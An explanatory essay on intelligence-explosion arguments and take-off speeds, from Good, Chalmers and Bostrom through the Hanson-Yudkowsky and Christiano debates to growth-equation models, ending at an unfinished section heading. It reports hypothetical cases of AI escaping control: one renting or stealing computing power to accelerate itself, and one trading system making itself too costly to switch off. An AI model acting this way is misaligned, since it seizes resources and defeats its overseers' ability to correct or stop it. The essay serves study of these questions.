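# Intelligence explosion and take-off speed: artificial god or artificial genius?

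## What are an intelligence explosion, a take-off, an artificial god and an artificial genius?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann was already thinking about machines that build better machines. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form and its name in the 1960s. For decades afterwards, most of the discussion took place in science fiction, on internet forums and at a few specialist institutes. The subject is now a practical matter because AI systems write much of the code that companies use to build the next ones.

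People who accept that an intelligence explosion could happen still disagree about how fast it would be. They also disagree about whether it would produce one system that all of humanity together could neither match nor correct, or a great many machines about as able as the best human scientists.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any human. If people designed it, then it could design something better than the best they could, and so something better than itself. Good concluded directly that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent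 machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition when they quote him.

Good's reasoning holds as far as the second machine. His definition compares a machine with people, so it leaves open how much better a designer the second machine is than the first. If it is only slightly better, and the next improvement is a good deal harder to find, the series stalls. An explosion requires each machine's gain in ability to be enough to produce the next gain. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't argue that this condition would be met.

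In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also listed ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, greater intelligence may not make for better design, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%. If gains halve like this, ability levels off at about 21% above the starting point, whereas steady gains of 10% would multiply it more than tenfold in twenty-five generations.

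To support the premise, Chalmers pointed to Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and they defeat the example. They weaken the premise less, because Chalmers needs it to hold only for one kind of system, over enough rounds (he suggests a hundred) to get far past the human level. Whether it does depends on how hard AI research becomes as it advances, not on how we define intelligence.

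Good was less certain in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into organisational problems it couldn't solve, as firms and countries do when they grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in the 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Those dates for the first machine were wrong, but the argument is about what happens after it arrives.

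### Recursive self-improvement and take-off

The mechanism in Good's argument is recursive self-improvement: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. A program that tunes itself to play better chess improves itself, but its gains don't compound unless it also gets better at tuning. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make this distinction using a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to avoid detection modifies itself without improving. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its task within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In strong recursive self-improvement, the system gets better at improving. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. Their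 standard is demanding, because the system must keep improving without people to supply the tests and check the results. AI can speed up AI research a great deal without meeting that standard.

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise the term. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom pictured machine intelligence passing the human level, then a point he called crossover, then the level at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally reaching "strong superintelligence". He classified take-offs by how long they take.

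| Take-off | Duration |
|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Slow | Decades or centuries |

Classifying take-offs by duration is useful because the duration determines which responses are feasible. A government could have time to pass a law during a slow take-off, but would barely have time to meet during a fast one.

Other writers define these speeds differently. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow take-off in which the economy might grow by 10 to 30% a year before accelerating further. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in under three years. A take-off could therefore be slow by the textbook's description but moderate by Bostrom's, and two people who both say they expect a slow take-off may have in mind timescales that differ by a factor of ten or more.

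"Intelligence explosion" is also used loosely, often to mean only very fast progress with AI doing much of the work. Good himself explained in a note to the 1962 essay that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, similarly concerns AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years.

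In the strict sense, the growth would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held throughout. Chalmers retells the standard illustration, which goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Say that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers. Now let the designers be machines that run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total is

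2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In the strict sense, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, so the strict sense is a claim about the shape of the curve on its way to whatever limit physics sets. It is a much stronger claim than steady exponential growth. Thorstad observes that an intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and that most proponents have had something faster in mind.

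The two senses require different evidence. A record year of AI progress supports the loose claim but provides little evidence about the strict one. Likewise, showing that nothing can grow to infinity does not rule out a century's progress in five years.

### Artificial god and artificial genius

A take-off can be described by how long it lasts and by what kind of system it produces, such as an artificial god or an artificial genius. An artificial god is a system so much more capable than humanity as a whole that people could neither match nor correct it. An artificial genius is a system at or somewhat above the level of the best human minds, possibly running in millions of copies, that still has to wait for experiments to finish, materials to arrive and institutions to decide.

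These are plain descriptions, not technical terms, and they don't imply worship or consciousness. People do sometimes use religious language about the subject, though. Good twice called his machine a *deus ex machina*, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a "Machine God".

The nearest technical terms are Chalmers's AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. They fit imperfectly because Chalmers compares the system with one person, while a god in the sense used here has to outclass everybody together, with their universities, armies and markets. That is closer to the top of Bostrom's series of marks.

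An artificial god differs from a collection of artificial geniuses in whether the outside world still slows it down and whether people can still correct it. The number of systems is a poor test, because Good noticed in 1962 that machines in close enough communication would make it "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Ten million copies of a genius that share everything they learn might add up to something no human organisation could match.

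Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, objects to the entire vertical scale and calls superhuman AI a kind of myth. In his view, intelligence is not a single quantity that runs from a small animal through a genius and onwards, so there is no single scale on which a machine could be "far beyond" us. Chalmers had already answered this objection by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument applies to any capacity that feeds on itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can write programs that are better programmers. If people can build a system with more of such a capacity than they have, that capacity will explode unless something intervenes, and so will any other capacity that rises with it. The reply works, but it doesn't show that all capacities rise together. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise this way than the capacity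 to be happy. An artificial god requires a very long list of abilities to rise together, including the ability to get things done among people who resist, whereas an artificial genius requires rather few.

### Speed and height

The debate about take-off mixes the question of how fast machine intelligence will rise with the question of how high. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept them apart in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He noted that von Neumann had talked of ever faster technological progress, but for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed. Fast or slow progress can either stop at a low level or reach a very high one, which gives four combinations.

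A fast take-off to an artificial god is the version best known from fiction. In this scenario, a company's system equals its best engineers on Monday. Overnight it finds a better learning method, its successor finds another before noon, and by Thursday the engineers are reading simplified explanations of decisions they cannot check. For this to happen, almost no step in the cycle of improvement can require waiting for a new chip, a factory or a long experiment.

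Now suppose every generation of machines has to wait for those same things. The people who built the first human-level system retire, and so do the people they trained. Each new system is a little better than the last and takes on a little more of the running of power grids, hospitals and defence. After seventy years, no committee of human experts could second-guess the latest system, and historians cannot agree on the year in which that became true. This slow route to an artificial god deserves more attention than it gets. It is compatible with the official form of Chalmers's argument, because he stipulates that "soon after" means "within decades" for both the step to AI+ and the step to AI++.

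Fast progress could also produce many artificial geniuses. A laboratory might train an artificial virologist as good as any alive and, within a year, run a million copies of it. By spring the copies have designed a vaccine against every known virus. The vaccines still have to wait for clinical trials, because human immune systems respond no faster than before. Forethought's century of progress in a few years could look much like this. Strictly speaking, the take-off is never completed, since the machines stay near the human level. Their number grows quickly, however, and Chalmers, with Solomonoff in mind, suggests calling this a "population explosion" of AI researchers.

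In the remaining case, a slow take-off produces many artificial geniuses. Hospitals, ministries and laboratories adopt artificial experts over forty years, roughly as they once adopted computers. Cancer survival improves every decade, and economists argue about whether the productivity figures show anything unusual. One of Good's fellow editors on the volume containing the 1962 essay added a note to it that fits this slow pace. The note said that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

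The speed of AI progress is weak evidence of how capable AI will eventually become, and the reverse is also true. Even if AI research has doubled its pace, AI may surpass the best human minds or level off near them. Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis mostly on the basis of growth rates. He separately asks its advocates to explain why a system several orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person would have "godlike powers".

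### Two thresholds

Writers often describe a single point of no return that combines at least two thresholds. For example, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an introduction for general readers, that AI is "inching ever-closer to a critical threshold" with great risks beyond it, and treats intelligence explosion, singularity and fast take-off as names for one event, machines surpassing human intelligence.

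One threshold is the point at which improvement sustains itself. Von Neumann had a general version of this idea. According to Zhang and colleagues, he held that machines below a critical size can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that "can become explosive". In AI, acceleration sustains itself if progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed.

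A related concept is Bostrom's crossover, the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a system far from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Even reaching crossover does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because a system could do all of its own research and still make smaller gains each time, such as 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%.

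The control threshold is the level of capability beyond which people could no longer correct or stop a system, whether or not the system improves itself. Good treated self-improvement and loss of control as separate matters from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and that whether it led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His phrase "docile enough", from 1965, likewise describes a world in which improvement has become self-sustaining and people are still in charge.

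An AI could also gain control before any intelligence explosion. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 6*, one reader imagined a stock-trading system, well short of general intelligence, that has arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin a wide range of powerful financial firms, while leaving it on makes them money. Such a system would not need to be able to improve itself, and the people best placed to stop it would want to keep it running.

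## Why did some expect a take-off of days and others of decades?

Forecasts of take-off differ so widely mainly because people disagree about where progress in AI comes from. If it comes from a few deep ideas, one team could find the missing one and get far ahead of everyone else within days or weeks. If it comes from thousands of small improvements that people make in different places and copy from one another, no team gets far ahead, and the pace depends on how fast a whole economy can change.

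### A few deep ideas or thousands of small ones

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson asked what would persuade a sensible investor to back UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for making better tools, keeps the best of them to itself, and plans to enter and dominate most industries once its costs are low enough. He then described a real team that had come close to trying this. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his group showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools were enough, Engelbart's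 group should have achieved a great deal more, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak recursion, since the group's tools did little to improve the few human brains that were designing them. An AI that can rewrite its own code has no such limit, and Yudkowsky argued that a process of improvement that feeds back on itself should either slow to a halt or keep accelerating. Steady improvement would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

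He also described how an AI might move from one outcome to the other. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then rents or steals ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement to its code runs on the larger machine. Yudkowsky expected the biggest jump to come when the AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do.

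Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether those gains would stay with one system or spread. In 2008, AI projects wrote most of their code from scratch, and two programs with different designs had no way to exchange what they had learned. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI's improvements to itself would stay within that system and build on one another. Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on standards, after which people who share improvements beat people who work alone. In the 2011 debate, Hanson compared intelligence to a good city, whose quality lies in thousands of details, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

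Each man had a favourite precedent, and Hanson's was economic history. He counted three great accelerations: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals entirely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. The places that industrialised first gained only a modest lead. Hanson thought the advantage of going first had shrunk because information had become easier to copy.

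Yudkowsky argued from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, yet only humans build power stations, so he concluded that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can greatly change what it can do. Hanson instead credited culture, through which humans accumulate knowledge. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species is good enough at passing things on, and then the benefits grow quickly. That would produce the same sudden rise without any great leap in brain design. Both explanations fit the facts, but they have different implications for AI. If Yudkowsky is right, a single better-designed system could get far ahead of all the others. If Hanson is right, the advantage goes to whoever is best at pooling knowledge, which could be a company with a million copies of one system but could just as well be an entire industry.

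Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on speed than their reputations suggest. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as growth by some twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that he expected it to take some years to bring an AI to the critical point and that his argument would still hold if the explosion itself took two years. Hanson agreed that growth could become very fast across the world as a whole, but he objected to the idea of a small project overtaking everybody else. He expected a long earlier period in which people move their knowledge into machines, a process he thought would be well under way within a century. Forecasts of a take-off lasting decades or more come mostly from people who think that machine intelligence will run into steeply diminishing returns.

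### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question about investment. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more intelligence to reinvest. He called the gains from this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and argued that their size determines whether an intelligence explosion happens.

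He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows when *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away when it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. They had time to shut it down only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the reactor's output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

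Some improvements to AI also take effect sooner than others. One that requires a new chip factory takes years, whereas one that requires only new software, or computers that somebody else already owns, takes effect almost at once. An AI that could sustain its growth on the quick improvements alone might far exceed human ability before anyone had finished the first factory. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and the reactor is not evidence about AI, but the comparison explains how someone can accept that hardware improves slowly and still expect a take-off of days.

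*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* sets out three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, because many computing problems require exponentially more work for each further step in performance. For example, if the gain from work is the base-10 logarithm of the amount done, a million units of work yield a gain of 6. Reinvesting that gain brings the total to 1,000,006 units, which yield 6.000003, so the second round adds almost nothing. A million artificial von Neumanns would then achieve little more than one, few people would bother to build them, and life would go on much as before for centuries.

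In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, which produces roughly exponential growth like that of the world economy over many decades. The first human-level AIs would join more than seven billion people and speed up growth a little, then more as they became cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had forecast that the world economy would eventually have a doubling time of between a month and a year.

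In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even without the late returns. Yudkowsky's main evidence was again evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't become drastically harder to find. Humans then transformed the world with farming, science and computers, but couldn't use these gains to make their brains larger or faster. An AI could, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

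This evidence counts against one version of the fizzle, in which intelligence stops improving somewhere below the human level. It is a much weaker guide to what happens above that level, because natural selection and engineers look for improvements in different ways and may get stuck in different places. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky answered that the human level is not special and that human thinking has obvious flaws, such as chasing false leads and clinging to silly ideas. He guessed that fixing such flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Neither had a measurement that could close the gap in Good's original argument.

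### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the same considerations into a single line:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. If recalcitrance doubles too, the pace doesn't change.

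The formula is close to a definition and favours neither side. Bostrom's case for a fast take-off depends on how he expected the two terms to change. He thought optimisation power would rise steeply around the human level, first because a promising project attracts money and staff, and then because a system past the crossover point supplies most of the effort itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low at that stage, especially if researchers found one crucial idea late, when plenty of computing power and digital text were already available to the system.

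| Who | Optimisation power | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Jumps when the AI becomes its own main designer | Low for a long way above the human level |
| Hanson | Comes from the whole economy, so that one system adds little | High for anyone working alone, because progress takes many small pieces |
| Christiano | Rises steadily as AI takes over more of the research | No sudden drop, because competing firms have already made the easy improvements |
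| Thorstad | Grows, but not fast enough to sustain an explosion | Rises as good ideas become harder to find |

Bostrom's argument about unused resources has become less convincing. If computing power is cheap and useful, a project will probably have bought a lot of it before its system reaches the human level. If reading the internet makes a system cleverer, the system will probably have read it by then too. Companies trained language models on a large part of the world's public text while the models were still far from able to do an engineer's job. A system that reaches the human level this way can't then leap ahead by reading the internet, because it has already done so.

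The argument about effort is stronger, but it also needs more support than Bostrom gave it. Successful projects often attract money without coming to rival the rest of the world. A single project can pull far ahead only if the effort it gets from its own AI outweighs everything its competitors can do with theirs.

### Why Christiano's "slow" is still fast

The research group AI Impacts observed that people seldom specify how to tell whether a take-off has happened. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without that earlier four-year doubling.

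An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At the 3 to 4% that Christiano in 2021 called the normal rate, doubling takes around twenty years. A "slow" take-off therefore starts with the world economy growing about five times as fast as normal and leads to an economy that doubles in a year. Most such take-offs would count as moderate in Bostrom's classification.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and that AI output triples every year. If we hold human output at 100, ignoring its ordinary growth, the figures are as follows.

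| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. Over the four years before that, it rose from 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth would make that a full doubling. The take-off therefore counts as slow, even though AI output goes from about a hundredth of human output to three times as much in five years. In year 2, an economist could still reasonably call AI's effect modest. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, it could go from 12.5 to 125 in a single year, doubling the total from 112.5 to 225, with no four-year doubling beforehand. So the line between slow and fast falls between two growth rates that would both feel extraordinarily fast to anyone living through them.

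Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of take-off, dislikes the usual terms because progress can be very fast even without sudden jumps. According to Scott Alexander's essay *davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected only about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them.

Christiano's reasoning was mainly economic. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is still worth using. If a company can raise the money to train a system that could take over the world, a rival could probably have made a fortune by spending half as much six months earlier on a weaker system that would still transform it. With so much to gain, many well-funded firms will look for every improvement, and none is likely to find an enormous one that the others have missed.

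He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange between the two, he described an AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The pace doubles again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. This acceleration is rapid by any normal standard, but AI takes over from human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. Christiano saw no reason to expect little change until AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

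Christiano also answered the argument from evolution. Chimpanzees were not selected for skill with technology, he argued, so it is no surprise that they are nearly useless at it, or that ability rose abruptly once a species evolved that could do it. But AI companies try to make every system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Richard Ngo examined this answer critically in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off. He called the arguments quite speculative, which seems right, because they all draw on a single evolutionary event that nobody can rerun.

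The disagreement affects how people should prepare for AI. Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that if one team will build the decisive system alone, it needs to get the technical details right in advance. The slower the take-off, the more it makes sense to prepare governments and companies to steer a series of new technologies.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that growth must pass through intermediate speeds. In the 2021 exchange, he said he expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He agreed that some earlier system would always look like a forerunner, but denied that one with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect. For example, nobody had launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.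 A nuclear reactor with a *k* of 0.999 has almost the same design as one with a *k* of 1.001, yet only the second sustains a chain reaction. He accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but thought the gap might be a month or an hour.

He also argued that regulation would make it hard for weaker AI to have any visible effect on economic output. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it. Better software doesn't make it legal to build more houses. On this view, AI would change the economy only once it was powerful enough to bypass the rules, and by then it would be too late.

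Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that investors would be looking in the right place. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of spending on transport, and the first atomic reactor for a tiny share of spending on military research. The world could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI and still be surprised by an odd prototype that somebody had built outside the mainstream.

Christiano replied that large jumps tend to happen in fields where few people have been working. AlphaGo improved so sharply on earlier Go programs because a large laboratory had entered a field that had belonged mostly to lone programmers. He didn't expect a similar jump in a field where companies had already invested trillions. He also complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out almost nothing that anyone could observe before the end. Asked about AI coding tools, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to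 be very surprised if they stagnated for five years, or if they improved dramatically within two.

Yudkowsky was right that economic output is a poor measure of what is happening inside an AI company. A company needs no regulator's approval to use its own models for its own research, so AI research could speed up enormously while hospitals and building sites carried on as before. This is a reason to distrust Christiano's test, but his argument about competition still holds. Even if none of the effects show up in national accounts, rival companies still want better research tools and still make the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires a large improvement that many rich and motivated competitors have all overlooked. This does happen, but it becomes less likely as more people look.

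### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objection

Chalmers made the case in a form that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the AI industry. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI at the human level before long.
2. If they do, AI+ (beyond any human) will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ (vastly beyond any human) will follow soon after.

Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, intervenes. Chalmers defended the second premise by arguing that people will probably reach human-level AI with a method they can extend, for example by adding computing power or refining the learning process, and that extending it will take them past that level. He defended the third by applying the proportionality thesis repeatedly.

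The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to challenge a premise, and the third is the easiest to challenge. Thorstad objects that it assumes rapid growth over many generations with very little support. He considers this an extraordinary claim and gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and vast increases in computing power have not brought equally vast increases in intelligence. Even if the first few generations improved quickly, he argues, it would take much more to show that the growth would continue over several orders of magnitude.

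The best reply to Thorstad is that the obstacles he lists have existed for a long time without stopping progress. Good ideas have been getting harder to find in many fields, but technology has kept advancing because societies have kept adding researchers. If AI systems can do research, every improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce, possibly faster than the problems get harder. Whether that happens depends on the growth equations and the numbers that go into them. The second part of the reply comes from Yudkowsky, who argues that returns will certainly diminish somewhere, but that anyone who expects this near the human level, rather than far above it, also needs to explain why.

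Thorstad's objection succeeds against the argument as Chalmers left it, since the third premise depends on how productive AI research turns out to be. Even if all three premises are true, they don't support a take-off of days, because Chalmers allowed decades for each of the later steps.

### How the predictions have fared

Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models came from something very much like that. He also had hopes for Cyc, a project to build a large store of common-sense knowledge, which did not lead to today's systems. However, he was right that AI would have to inherit much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, which it did through training on the world's text. He was also right that computing power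 and content would matter a great deal, and that several competitors would stay close together.

Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need relatively little data, and when someone asked whether he was using neural networks to build AI, he answered "emphatically not". The systems that succeeded are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Developers now routinely download a trained model and build on it, which is close to the trade in ready-made knowledge between AI systems that he thought unlikely. But he also doubted that anyone could automate a single demanding job, such as biological research, without building something that could learn many other jobs. That was a good prediction, since the most useful systems today are general, and the same model can write software, translate and work on mathematics.

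The predictions from 2021 are easier to check. Christiano said that coding assistants would start out poor, improve steadily, and make programming much faster well before any take-off was complete. This has happened, but he underestimated how fast revenue would grow. He suggested that Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double annually, which would have brought it to about $160 million by 2025. In late 2025, Anthropic and the maker of the coding tool Cursor each reported annualised revenue of more than $1 billion from their coding products.

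Christiano also expected investment in AI to climb towards trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2025, the largest technology companies were together spending several hundred billion dollars a year, mostly on data centres, which is closer to Christiano's forecast. But Christiano wrongly expected the chip designer Nvidia to lose its large profit margin to competitors, and it became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky did better on the economy as a whole, since world output has continued to grow at roughly 3% a year even though AI has spread very quickly.

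The progress of 2023 to 2026 therefore favours Christiano, but only moderately. His view required AI to become useful, profitable and widely used before it became overwhelming. Yudkowsky's view allowed for this but did not predict it, so it gains no credit from AI having developed this way. The evidence counts most strongly against the scenario in which a small team in a basement surprises an inattentive world, because the leading companies are now enormous, watch one another closely and release new models every few months.

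But the two sides disagree most about what happens once AI does nearly all the work of improving AI, and the record so far comes from a period when people still did much of it. Progress could be steady up to that point and still accelerate suddenly afterwards. Similarly, when a reactor's *k* is slightly below 1, it responds smoothly and levels off each time its operators pull the control rod out further.

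By Christiano's test, the take-off has not begun, and time for a slow one may be running out. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2029. For the take-off to count as slow, output would have to double over an earlier four-year period, 2025 to 2028 at the latest. Two of those years have almost passed with growth of about 3%, so output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy before 2030 should therefore probably expect a take-off that is fast by this test, even if AI keeps improving as smoothly as it has so far.

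## When does AI research by AI speed itself up, and when does it fizzle out?

Good's missing premise and Yudkowsky's *k* both concern whether one round of improvement in AI is enough to bring about the next. Economists have an equation for how research effort turns into better technology, and several have adapted it to AI over the past decade. When AI systems do the research, the equation has a threshold above which AI progress keeps speeding up, even if nobody adds researchers or chips, and below which each doubling takes longer than the one before.

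### Two drags on research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a law for the growth of ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, Ȧ is how much it rises per month, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponents λ and β represent two effects that slow research.

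The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once only double the rate of progress, because they repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount to *A* every year, so *A* might go from 100 to 110 to 120 while its growth rate falls from 10% to 9%. If β is above 1, the yearly increase shrinks too.

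With a fixed staff, then, percentage growth always slows down. Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, and restoring it takes 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the staff must quadruple with every doubling. Many fields fit this pattern. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more researchers to keep progress at the same pace. Jones argued that technology kept growing anyway because it had supported an ever larger population, and so more people to have ideas.

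### Letting AI supply the labour

Human populations take decades to respond to better technology, but a population of AI researchers can grow as soon as somebody installs the new software. If *C* is the computing power set aside for running AI researchers, and *A* now stands for how efficiently they run, the number of researchers is

L = C · A

Twice the efficiency means twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's law gives

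Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, only *A* changes, and the equation reduces to Ȧ = k·A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

Every doubling of *A* now doubles the research staff, but keeping the growth rate steady takes 2^(β/λ) times the staff. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1, the doubled staff is more than enough, and growth speeds up. If λ is smaller than β, the doubled staff is too small and growth slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion unless they are steep enough to offset the doubling of staff.

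Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which gives the following times.

| *r* | First two doublings | Tenth doubling alone | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. After the first year the three cases are only a month or two apart, so people could easily mistake the early part of an explosion for steady growth. "Fizzle" is a slightly misleading word for the last row, because even though progress is slowing down, after ten years the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers. At *r* = 1.2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 46 months, which is impossible because no real research loop can run infinitely fast.

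In this model, the number of AI researchers explodes, but each is exactly as good as the first. It therefore describes a growing population of artificial geniuses and leaves out any progress towards an artificial god. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more productive. He adds that there is still no proper model of growing intelligence.

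### Is the return to research high enough?

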